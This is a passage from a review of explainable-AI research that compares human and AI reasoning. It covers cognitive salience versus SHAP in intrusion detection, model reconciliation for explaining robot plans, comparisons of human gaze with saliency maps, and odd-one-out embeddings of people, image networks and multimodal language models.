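Part of the reason may be the unit, since sbytes is measured in single bytes. The logarithmic similarity that they used for counts flattens as the count grows. One more byte changes the similarity by about 0.14 when the connection has 10 bytes, but by only 0.0014 when it has 1,000. If they differentiated with respect to the raw count, sbytes would have a tiny salience per byte even if doubling it would change the classification. A random forest splits each feature at thresholds, so its ranking doesn't depend on the unit.

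The two rankings also differ in scope, because a forest's importance scores cover the whole model and salience applies to a single decision. Thomson, Cranford and colleagues make this distinction in *Comparison of cognitively-inspired salience and feature importance techniques in intrusion detection datasets* (2024), which compares salience with established measures of importance that identify the features that improve a model's overall performance. The abstract doesn't give the result. SHAP is a closer match for salience because it also explains single decisions.

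### The direct comparison with SHAP

In *Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability in Intrusion Detection Datasets*, Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere (2025) compared cognitive salience with SHAP values on three datasets: UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. They traced classifiers by storing a classifier's decisions in place of the true labels, so the salience describes a model of the classifier.

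According to the abstract, salience can be computed in close to real time and is "more scalable than Tree-based SHAP techniques", and the paper discusses where the two methods differ. The abstract gives no measure of agreement between them, no running times and no examples of disagreement. Still, the known computational complexity of the algorithms suggests when the claim about scaling should hold.

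Calculating SHAP values directly from the formula is very slow, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature and reaches about a trillion with 40 features. Tree SHAP avoids this for decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that its computing time for one prediction is at most on the order of T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the maximum depth. A later algorithm in *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D. The time needed to compute cognitive salience grows with the number of stored instances and the number of features, since the formula uses a similarity and a derivative for each feature of each instance.

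Take an invented forest of 100 trees, each with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 20, and suppose there are 40 features. Leaving out constant factors, the costs of explaining one prediction are roughly:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original Tree SHAP | 40,000,000 |
| Linear TreeShap | 2,000,000 |
| Cognitive salience, 175,000 instances | 7,000,000 |
| Cognitive salience, 900 instances | 36,000 |

In this comparison, salience is faster than the original Tree SHAP even with the full training set in memory, but slower than the newer version. With a small memory, it is much faster than both. Constant factors could easily change the order of the closer entries. More importantly, a small memory makes the method faster but less accurate, so a fair timing would also report how often the memory model reproduces the classifier's decisions. Tree SHAP doesn't have this trade-off because it gives exact values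 for the forest itself. A faster alternative may be more useful for neural networks, where SHAP usually has to rely on approximations.

The abstract also presents the effect of recency, frequency and order on salience as an advantage, even when the model represents a machine learning system. But a trained random forest gives the same answer whatever the order of its past decisions, so the group's reason for leaving decay out of its models of reinforcement learning agents applies here too.

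### What agreement between the two would show

A high correlation between the two measures would not show that either is right, because neither is a ground truth. Both could follow something other than what the classifier needs for its task. In *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*, Benedict Clark and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens with common attribution methods, which tend to highlight prominent features in the data even when they aren't informative. ("Salience" here means prominence, not the derivative of a blended answer.) Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining these methods' earlier successes, because the prominent features may have happened to be informative too.

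Disagreement between SHAP and salience is no easier to interpret. The predator example shows that the two measures can differ on the same model even when both are calculated correctly. In the 2025 comparison, SHAP may also describe the classifier while salience describes the memory model that copies it, so a gap could come from the measure or from the copy. Running SHAP on the memory model as well would separate the two causes. The gap comes from the copy if the SHAP values for the two models differ, and from the measure if they match but salience differs. This calculation is also useful in psychology, and *Insights into the mind using tools from Explainable AI* argues for applying SHAP to cognitive models in general.

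Tracing may not distinguish well between accurate classifiers. Two classifiers that each label 96% of connections correctly can disagree on at most 8% of them. Their traced memories would be nearly identical, and their salience profiles usually would be too, even if one classifier relied on sttl and the other on a feature that usually varies with it. Agreement between salience and SHAP might then show only that both reflect patterns in the data. A memory filled with the true labels would be a useful control. If its saliences matched the classifier's SHAP values just as well, tracing would have added nothing specific to that classifier. Storing the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of its classifications would preserve more of the difference between classifiers.

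The most direct way to compare salience with SHAP is the test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for SHAP, in which the researcher identifies the user's question and then queries the classifier repeatedly. For example, if an analyst wants to know whether a lower dload would have cancelled an alert, the researcher can lower dload by a realistic amount and run the classifier again. Doing this for the features on which salience and SHAP disagree most would show which measure better predicts the classifier's response.

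### The missing analyst

The network studies develop the AI side of common ground modelling. The 2024 experiment involved no human analysts, and the abstracts of the other two papers mention the ability to trace an "individual decision maker" but describe no data from one. So there is no sign that anyone compared an analyst's salience profile with a classifier's.

In their 2024 paper, Thomson and colleagues propose a decision aid that mirrors an analyst's decisions, detects when she is probably making a biased one, and shows her which features deserve more weight. To build it, they would need her decisions on many connections, including some whose true labels they know.

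Such a system could use SHAP instead of cognitive salience. A researcher can calculate SHAP values for any model she can run with different feature values, so she can calculate them for a memory model of the analyst as easily as for the classifier. The case for modelling the analyst therefore doesn't depend on which measure is better.

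## Comparing the AI's plan with the plan a person expects

A group at Arizona State University compares a person with an AI by representing both as planning models, which list the facts of a situation and the actions an agent can take in it. This method doesn't require ACT-R or any measure of feature importance. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot needs to explain its plan when the plan is best in the robot's own model but not in a person's model of the robot. The explanation should correct the person's model until the plan makes sense, which they call model reconciliation.

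### Two planning models

A planning model contains the facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

Write R for the robot's model and H for the model that the person has of the robot. C(π, R) is the cost of plan π in the robot's model, and C\*(R) is the cost of the cheapest plan there. A plan that doesn't work in a model has an infinite cost in it. The robot needs to explain its plan when

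C(π, R) = C\*(R) but C(π, H) > C\*(H)

A complete explanation is a set of corrections E that makes the plan optimal in the person's model as well:

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

Every correction must agree with R, so the robot can't justify a plan with facts that its own model contradicts.

Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. So to carry a block across a room, the robot picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who thinks Fetch can move in any posture will see the tucking as a wasted step.

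The plan becomes optimal in her model once she learns that moving requires a tucked arm. This single correction is a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections that makes an explanation complete.

But this explanation can stop working when she learns more. Suppose she finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. She will think the robot has to crouch as a separate step, and its plan will look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of corrections after which no further true correction can make the plan look worse than an alternative. For Fetch, it consists of the facts that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

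Even this explanation leaves out that the arm has to be tucked. If tucking and crouching take the same effort, she will believe that crouching alone would work just as well. The robot's plan satisfies the definition because it is tied for best in her model, but she still doesn't know why the robot tucks its arm. If she steered the robot herself, she might well topple it.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

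To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model and tries each correction alone, then pairs, and so on. It solves the planning problem again for each corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal. It can save time by first trying corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and adds the person's mistakes and gaps to it. The aim is to find the largest set of these differences for which the plan stays optimal no matter which of them the person keeps. The explanation includes all the other differences.

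Both searches can be slow, because n differences between the models give up to 2ⁿ corrected models to check. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports times for a related search on six problems. The search took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

### A blocked corridor

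The same paper describes a robot searching a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, who has only the map from before the disaster. She expects the robot to take a corridor that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route goes through two openings where walls have collapsed. It could also clear a different pile of rubble and take a third route, which is slow.

Suppose the corridor would take 4 minutes if it were clear, the openings take 6, and clearing the rubble takes 11 (the times are invented). The best route on the commander's map then depends on what the robot tells her:

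| What the robot tells her | Best route on her map | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor | 4 |
| Both openings exist | Corridor | 4 |
| The corridor is blocked | Clear the rubble | 11 |
| The corridor is blocked and one opening exists | Clear the rubble | 11 |
| The corridor is blocked and both openings exist | Openings | 6 |

The robot has to give all three corrections to justify going through the openings, and the algorithm produced these same three in the paper's demonstration. If the route through the openings took only 3 minutes, two corrections would be enough, because that route would be faster than even a clear corridor. The commander would still believe that the corridor is open.

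The smallest explanation may not be unique. If rubble blocked the corridor in two places, the robot could mention either. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such equivalent corrections differently. The algorithm treats all corrections as equally important by default, but a researcher can give each its own weight.

### Explaining a plan or changing it

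The robot could clear the rubble instead of going through the openings. It would then only have to explain that the corridor is blocked. Planning researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to what the person expects. Such a plan needs little or no explanation.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati combine the two options by choosing the plan and explanation that minimise

|E| + α · (C(π, R) − C\*(R))

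where |E| is the number of corrections and the term in brackets is the extra cost of the plan to the robot. The weight α is the number of corrections the robot would give to save one unit of cost. In the corridor example, going through the openings scores 3 and clearing the rubble scores 1 + 5α. The robot should therefore clear the rubble if α is below 0.4 and explain the openings if it is above.

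The paper also gives average figures for the plans in a user study:

| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

If these figures described a single case, the compromise would be the best choice for any α between about 0.13 and 0.5. The averages come from different sets of plans, so this range is only an illustration.

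Changing the plan makes sense when communication is difficult, as it may be for a robot in a collapsed building. But the formula includes only the robot's costs. If the robot clears the rubble, the commander will think it took the fastest route, and she won't learn about the openings, which she might want to use for another team.

### Tests with people

In a 2019 paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory in two studies that used maps of a damaged building.

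In the first study, 22 students took the robot's part. Each explained 12 plans to an imaginary teammate who had a different map, by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The researchers suggest that the first group listed everything because the maps were small and there was no time limit.

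This is weak evidence that people naturally explain plans in this way, because both groups were instructed to make the plan correct and optimal on the teammate's map, which is the definition of a complete explanation. The students' unprompted choices are more revealing. Some compared the cost of the plan with that of other routes. Others left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot drives through it. The students were also more confident that map changes were necessary for an explanation than that they were sufficient.

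In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a planned route and had to decide whether the route was optimal or only workable. They won 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also skip a map. When the map showed the robot's best plan, the explanation was one of three kinds, chosen at random: a minimally complete one, a list of all the differences, or a list of only the differences that involved actions in the plan. The last kind was not always enough to prove that the plan was optimal.

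People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. However, someone who always answered "optimal" would also have done well, because that was the right answer for every explanation of the first two kinds, and for the third kind on at least seven of the 12 maps. If the three kinds were equally common, this strategy would have been right at least 86% of the time.

The maps where the third kind of explanation could not prove the plan optimal are therefore the best test, and people did well on those too. But the robot's plan was optimal on those maps, and the researchers counted "workable" as the right answer because the explanation left that impression. The study shows that people draw the conclusions the theory predicts from the facts they receive, but not that the explanations made them better judges of the robot. Most people came to trust the robot more, but it never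 proposed a plan that failed, so the study didn't test whether they would have caught a bad one.

The theory was less successful at predicting when people want an explanation. People asked for one in about a third of cases where the plan was already optimal on their map, and did not ask for one in about 40% of cases where it wasn't. The first figure comes from only 40 cases. The second is hard to check because the 2017 paper on balancing reports 382 plans that needed explaining, although 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen at most 324.

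Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution, and the missing ones mostly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. The 5-point deduction for an explanation probably discouraged few people. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking made sense if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Some people may also have assumed that their map was out of date, as the instructions had warned. Whatever the reasons, a robot that offered explanations only when the two models disagreed would often have misjudged what these people wanted. One group also asked for explanations much more often than the other, so a single value of α would not suit everyone.

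### When the robot has to guess what the person believes

The algorithm needs the person's complete model. This requirement is reasonable in the search-and-rescue case because everyone starts with the same map. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes several methods for cases where the robot has less information about that model.

If the robot is unsure about only a few of the person's beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works whichever of those beliefs she holds. Four uncertain beliefs give 16 possible models, but the algorithm has to check only two. In the most permissive model, every doubtful path is open and no doubtful precondition applies. Any plan that works in another model also works in this one, so if no plan is better than the robot's here, none is better in the other models. In the most restrictive model, every doubtful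 path is closed and every doubtful precondition applies, so if the robot's plan works there, it works in all 16.

Such an explanation may tell the person things she already knows. In the book's example, one of the three corrections is that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, which the commander knew. The robot can avoid this by asking about a belief before correcting it, and sometimes her answer shows that no explanation is needed. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could be accused of lying by omission if it uses her answers to say less.

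If the robot has no model of the person, researchers can show other people a plan together with various facts about the robot and ask which steps make sense. They then train a classifier on the answers and search for the smallest set of facts that leads the classifier to label every step as making sense. This method doesn't require anyone to write down the person's beliefs or assume that she plans perfectly. But it works only if she resembles the people who supplied the answers, and it can't identify which belief misled her.

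In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person prompts the explanation by asking why the plan doesn't do something else, and the planner turns her question into an extra constraint. If the commander asks why the robot didn't clear the rubble, the planner can find the best plan that does and show her that it takes 11 minutes instead of 6. The robot doesn't have to guess what she believes, but she has to notice that something is odd. An expert watching the StarCraft agent on a clear layout would have no reason to ask.

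### Choosing the fact most likely to be new

A household robot can learn what one person believes from months of living with her. Spillner and colleagues presented a proposal for this at a workshop in 2023. Their robot reasons from facts, such as the temperature on the patio, and rules, such as that very large items don't fit in the fridge. Each fact or rule gains support when the robot has some sign that the user shares it:

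| Support | Fact | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars | The user told the robot | The user explicitly endorsed it |
| Two stars | The robot knows that the user has perceived it | The user has applied it herself |
| One star | The user has agreed with it in the past | The robot applied it and the user didn't object |

When the user asks why the robot did something, the robot checks the facts and rules behind its decision and mentions the one with the least support. In one version of the birthday cake story, the user expected the robot to put the cake in the hallway, which she thought was as cool as the patio. The temperature outside is the only part of the robot's reasoning that has no support, so the robot tells her that the patio is cool.

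Choosing the most influential fact or rule could easily give a less helpful answer. The rule about large items overrides the usual rule about the fridge, but the user already knows that the cake won't fit. Spillner and colleagues argue that the user probably shares the most salient features of a decision, so mentioning them won't tell her why she and the robot disagree. Explaining an AI by its own salience profile is open to this objection, but comparing that profile with the user's would avoid it if the comparison picked out the features where they differ.

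The proposal has its own weaknesses. A rule gets a star when the user doesn't object, but she may not have noticed where the robot put last week's leftovers. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several facts may have no support and that people change their minds, but they don't describe any test with users.

A fact can also be new to the user without answering her question. Suppose the robot also relied on the patio door being unlocked, which she didn't know. Telling her this would not explain why the robot rejected the hallway. Model reconciliation would rule it out as a complete explanation, because the hallway would still look like the better choice in her model. The robot could combine the two methods, using the record of past conversations to help estimate which facts she already knows and the search to find the facts that would change her conclusion.

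### Exact beliefs and graded influence

Both model reconciliation and the method of Spillner and colleagues can express a disagreement as a belief, whereas a salience profile gives only the influence of each feature. In the gridworld game, a salience profile can show that the predator's distance mattered to the players. A planning model can also include the reason: standing still two steps away makes the predator attack. If a new player didn't know this, the robot could tell her.

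Comparing the plans this way requires a written list of the AI's actions and their effects. A robot with a planner already has one, but for a trained network, a researcher would have to build it from the network's behaviour. Common ground modelling needs only a list of features and a record of decisions.

Planning models also represent gradual influences poorly, because they treat a path as open or closed and a plan as optimal or not. A salience profile can show that a player becomes steadily less likely to wait as the predator moves away, but a list of preconditions can't. Action costs can partly make up for this. In the corridor example, the robot could say that clearing the rubble takes 11 minutes and that it would do so only if it took less than 6, which tells the commander how much the time would have to fall before the plan changed.

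The two approaches also need different information about the person. A memory model filled with her own moves captures only her task model, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn against using people's own behaviour to infer what they expect of a robot. Model reconciliation starts from her model of the AI, but usually assumes that she can find the best plan in it. The 2019 study suggests that people often can't. A memory model filled with her predictions of the robot's moves would avoid both problems. The search for an explanation could then stop when the memory model predicts the robot's plan, even if that plan isn't optimal in her model of the AI. Researchers would still have to find out how each new fact changes her predictions, because a record of past predictions doesn't contain that information.

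## Comparing people and neural networks on the same images and judgements

Planning models and memory models both need a written list of facts or features, which nobody has for an ordinary photograph. Researchers who compare people with image-recognition networks therefore often apply the same measuring procedure to both and compare the results, without a cognitive model of either. Some procedures measure which parts of an image affect each one's judgements, and others measure which objects each one treats as similar.

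### Eye movements and saliency maps

An eye tracker records where a person looks during a task, and researchers blur these points into a heat map. They can then calculate, pixel by pixel, how closely the heat map correlates with the network's saliency map for the same image.

In *Towards the next generation explainable AI that promotes AI-human mutual understanding*, Hsiao and Chan propose building explanations on such comparisons. Their system would separately infer how the user does the task (her task model) and what she understands of the AI's strategy (her model of the AI). It would then explain the AI by comparing its strategy with hers, much as a teacher starts from a pupil's own method.

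Their group tested the first part of this programme, the comparison of gaze with saliency maps, on two tasks in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The first task used 144 images of 18 kinds of object, such as lions, lemons and laptops. People had either named the object or typed an explanation of why the image belonged to its class. In the second task, 49 people searched 160 driving scenes for vehicles, and 27 people searched another 160. The researchers made saliency maps for two networks that classify images and two that detect objects, using Grad-CAM, a common method based on the network's gradients, and several variants of it.

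They also tested whether each map identified the regions that affected the network's output. They deleted the most highlighted parts of the image step by step, or added them to a black image the same way, and recorded the network's confidence. They ran the same test on the gaze maps, treating a person's eye movements as an explanation of the network.

In the classification task, the gaze maps were worse than the saliency maps at identifying the influential regions, which suggests that people and networks relied on different parts of the image. In the driving scenes, the gaze maps were mostly better, even though they came from people who knew nothing about the networks and the saliency maps were calculated from the networks themselves.

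Liu and colleagues infer that existing saliency maps missed much of what the detectors used, and that people and detectors may use similar information. The first inference is safer. A blurred gaze map covers a vehicle in one smooth patch, so adding the highlighted parts of the image soon gives the detector an intact vehicle, whereas a fragmented saliency map adds scattered pieces. Any smooth patch over each vehicle might score as well, which the researchers could check by blurring a map of the vehicles' labelled positions, without any gaze data, and scoring the result.

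### Training an explanation to look human

In a second study, Liu and colleagues adjusted the saliency maps to resemble gaze as closely as possible. Their method learns only eight numbers, which control how much to blur the map and how to weight positive and negative values. On new driving scenes, the adjusted maps correlated with gaze at over 0.7. They also did better on nearly all the tests of how much the highlighted areas influenced the detectors, but mostly did slightly worse in the classification task.

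How closely a map resembled human gaze was a poor guide to whether it was right about a particular driving scene. When the researchers added parts of the image, the correlation between this resemblance and the map's score was 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other. When they deleted parts, they found no significant correlation.

Human-looking maps carry a further risk for common ground modelling, because the method is meant to find differences between the person and the AI. Suppose someone adjusted the StarCraft agent's saliency maps to match an expert's gaze. The expert looks at a green beacon in her path, so the adjusted map would tend to highlight it too, giving her even more reason to believe that the agent checks for obstacles.

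### What a gaze map and a saliency map leave out

People can look at something without being influenced by it, and the same caution applies to cognitive salience in ACT-R models. Gaze also depends on the instructions. In Liu and colleagues' classification study, people's gaze was closer to the networks' saliency maps when they were explaining images than when they were naming the same images. In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification and implications for explainable AI*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that individuals also differ in where they look while explaining, so an average gaze map may not describe any of them.

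In a language or vision model, *attention* often means the weights with which the network combines parts of its input. These weights don't reliably show which inputs drive a prediction, so a map made from them may be wrong. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) therefore treats attention maps only as suggestive and bases its conclusions on the models' behaviour.

Some recent comparisons examine only the network's output, not its computation. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), ten people viewed 33 scenes, and the researchers prompted GPT-4o to list weighted locations in each scene, which they turned into a heat map. The maps corresponded meaningfully to people's average gaze. But GPT-4o could predict where people look without relying on the same places in any other task.

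*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) measures agreement between networks separately from agreement with human gaze, because two networks can have similar attention maps that both match human gaze poorly.

### Overlap with a marked region

Recording eye movements is slow, so another approach compares the saliency map with a region that a person has marked in the image. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, use three overlap scores. Write G for the set of marked pixels and S for the set of pixels that the saliency method selects. The scores are

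IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only if the two regions are identical. Ground truth coverage is the share of the marked region that the saliency map includes, and saliency coverage is the share of the saliency map that falls inside the marked region.

Take an invented image of 100 squares in which a dog occupies 20. Three networks all label it correctly:

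| Squares highlighted | Highlighted squares on the dog | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The IoU is the same for all three networks, but the first seems to rely on part of the dog, perhaps its face, and the second on the dog and most of the background. The third relies on part of the dog and part of the background.

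Boggust and colleagues combined these scores with whether the prediction was correct and found eight recurring patterns. A network could correctly label a locomotive while its saliency map covered the tracks, or mislabel an animal as an arctic fox because of the snow. A user can sort thousands of images by these patterns instead of inspecting saliency maps one by one. The team worked with a dermatologist and a machine learning researcher to show how sorting images this way could reveal reasons to doubt a network.

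The scores should be compared with a chance baseline, which depends on the sizes of the regions. If the highlighted squares were placed at random, saliency coverage would on average equal the share of the image that the dog fills. That share is 0.20 here, so the third network's 0.40 is twice the chance level. If the dog filled 80 squares, a random map would score 0.80 on average.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may have used the background or the saliency method may have misidentified what the network used. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute the reliability of saliency methods, but treat this as a separate problem. In their main image examples, the marked region is a box around the object. The box shows where the object is but not what a person used to recognise it, which may well have included the tracks.

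### Comparing confusions with a human hierarchy

Overlap scores show where a network's evidence lies but not how it groups things. Some of the same researchers later developed a method that infers these groupings from the network's uncertainty (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024, *Abstraction Alignment*). They assume that if a network often confuses two things, it represents them as similar.

The method starts with a hierarchy that people have already written down. In the image dataset CIFAR-100, for example, 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. The software adds up the network's confidence in the classes within each group. It then calculates the entropy for the classes and for the groups. Entropy is high when confidence is spread over many options. The *abstraction match* is the fall in entropy from the classes to the groups.

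The paper compares three images for which the network divided its confidence roughly 60/20/20. The following figures use exactly that split and partly invented classes:

| Classes, in order of confidence | Entropy over classes (bits) | Entropy over groups (bits) | Abstraction match (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, oak, pine | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Elephant, mushroom, rocket | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

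In the first row, the network's output clearly indicates a tree but not which kind. In the last row, the network confuses categories from three unrelated groups, which may mean that it groups things in a way people don't.

The shark falls in between because the hierarchy classes it as a fish and the other two as aquatic mammals. That classification is biologically correct, but someone looking at a small, blurry photograph might well group the animals as the network did, so the mismatch could be a reason to change the hierarchy. Four medical experts who used the method to examine a set of hospital records also found that some of the problems lay in the disease hierarchy itself, and that the dataset's grouping of diseases didn't always follow the World Health Organization's standards.

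On the CIFAR-100 test images, most of the network's mistakes did not fit the human hierarchy. Boggust and colleagues attribute this to the network grouping concepts by visual properties such as colour rather than by biology or use. They use a separate score, *concept co-confusion*, to find the pairs of concepts that most often split the network's confidence.

The method relies on uncertainty, so it can't detect confident mistakes. A network that labels an elephant a mushroom with 100% confidence has zero entropy at both levels, so its abstraction match is zero, the same as for a network that is certain and right. The hierarchy also represents collective knowledge, so the comparison can't show what a particular user believes.

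### Which of three is the odd one out

Researchers can also use people's choices to infer how they group objects, without using a hierarchy. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the main method for analysing these choices, explains that whether two objects go together depends on the third. For example, tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine.

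The method gives each object a list of weights, one for each of several unnamed dimensions. The weights can't be negative. Write xᵢ for the weights of object i, and xᵢ·xⱼ for the sum obtained by multiplying two objects' weights dimension by dimension. The probability that someone pairs i with j, and so rejects k, is

P = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The software starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each object has weight on only a few dimensions. The resulting set of weights is called an embedding. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

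An invented embedding with two dimensions shows how this reproduces the effect of the third object:

| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 |
| Milk | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

Given tomato, milk and table, the model rejects the table with a probability of 0.83. When wine replaces the table, the model rejects the tomato with a probability of 0.79. A researcher can find out why by removing one dimension and recalculating. The choice depends on "drink", because removing that dimension lowers the probability of rejecting the tomato to 0.15, while removing "food" raises it to 0.91.

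The same software can fit an embedding to a network's choices, which gives one set of dimensions for people and one for the network, both in the same format. Nobody has to choose these dimensions beforehand, unlike the features in a memory model.

### People and an image network

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares people with VGG-16, an older image-classification network that psychologists often study. The human data were 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. The network data came from 24,102 images of the same objects, used in 20 million sets of three.

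VGG-16 can't do the odd-one-out task, so the researchers worked out its choices from the activity of its second-to-last layer. They measured how similar each pair of images was by multiplying their activity values, number by number, and treated the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. The embeddings had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, rated each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or mixed. Semantic dimensions were clearly the most important for people. Visual and mixed ones were more important for VGG-16, and the researchers found the same bias in four other networks. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

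The usual methods of interpretation did not expose these differences. Heat maps, images generated to maximise a dimension, and edits to an image's colour or shape all seemed to confirm that the network's dimensions matched their labels. Mahner and colleagues found the differences by comparing closely correlated pairs of human and network dimensions. Some images of animals scored low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. This supports the premise of common ground modelling that examining the AI alone isn't enough.

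The researchers also removed each dimension in turn for 10 million sets of three images. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice because of quite different dimensions, as in the clear beacon layout.

### People and multimodal language models

Language models can do the task themselves. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. They compared these with human choices about the same 1,854 objects and used 66 dimensions for each party:

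| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices the embedding predicts (%) | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Highest achievable, given inconsistent answers (%) | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Above that baseline, the embeddings capture about 74% of what is predictable in each AI model's choices and 91% in people's, so their dimensions leave out more of what determines the AI models' choices.

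People had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black" that the AI models lacked. The AI models had narrower categories, such as frozen treats and livestock. Du and colleagues give an example in which people chose by colour and a language model chose by whether the objects were protective.

ChatGPT-3.5 could hardly have used colour, because the descriptions it read were mostly general definitions. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the particular images would have made its choices more humanlike. The absence of colour dimensions is more informative for Gemini, which saw the photographs. The ChatGPT-3.5 result does agree with the findings of Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), who studied about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* and found that models trained only on language did not recover the sensory and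 motor features of human concepts.

Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 sets of three and found that notable differences from people remained. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people agreed on 47% of choices about materials, compared with 33% expected by chance. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree. Both models are now several generations old, so neither result shows how the latest models would do.

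People seem to rely on meaning when compared with VGG-16 and on appearance when compared with ChatGPT-3.5, although both comparisons use largely the same human choices. The explanation "you go by meaning and the AI goes by appearance" would therefore be true only of a particular AI.

The results also depend on how researchers obtain an AI's choices. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, both by asking it and by measuring distances between its internal representations of the images. The resulting similarities correlated 0.70 with people's when the researchers asked the model and 0.42 when they measured distances. The internal measurements came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part, so the two methods may have tested different stages of processing. Mahner and colleagues' results for VGG-16 also describe only one layer, and a different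 measure of similarity might give different choices.

### Sharing a dimension without giving it the same weight

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du and colleagues' results as evidence that models and people organise concepts in similar ways. The matching dimensions support this, but a correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard for a match, since one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

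A person and a network can make different choices even when their dimensions correlate perfectly. Suppose a network has the same invented embedding as the person above, except that all its "drink" weights are half as large. The correlation between the two "drink" dimensions is 1, but given tomato, milk and wine, the network rejects the wine with a probability of 0.59, while the person would probably reject the tomato. Counting matched dimensions would miss this difference, but removing each dimension in turn from both embeddings would reveal it.

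Some evidence suggests that networks differ from people in this way. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) stretched and recombined the dimensions of many networks' representations to fit human choices. This improved the networks' predictions of people's choices, so some of the relevant information must already have been in the representations. Other human dimensions remained hard to recover. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt could direct a language model to a property such as "red". This would also work only if the model can already use that property.

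### Thousands of images or one person's decision

These methods cover far more material than memory models have so far. Once software can query a network, collecting another million choices takes little effort. The dimensions come from the data, but people still have to name them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), language models described 1,059 dimensions from many vision networks, and their descriptions tracked human ratings but could not replace them.

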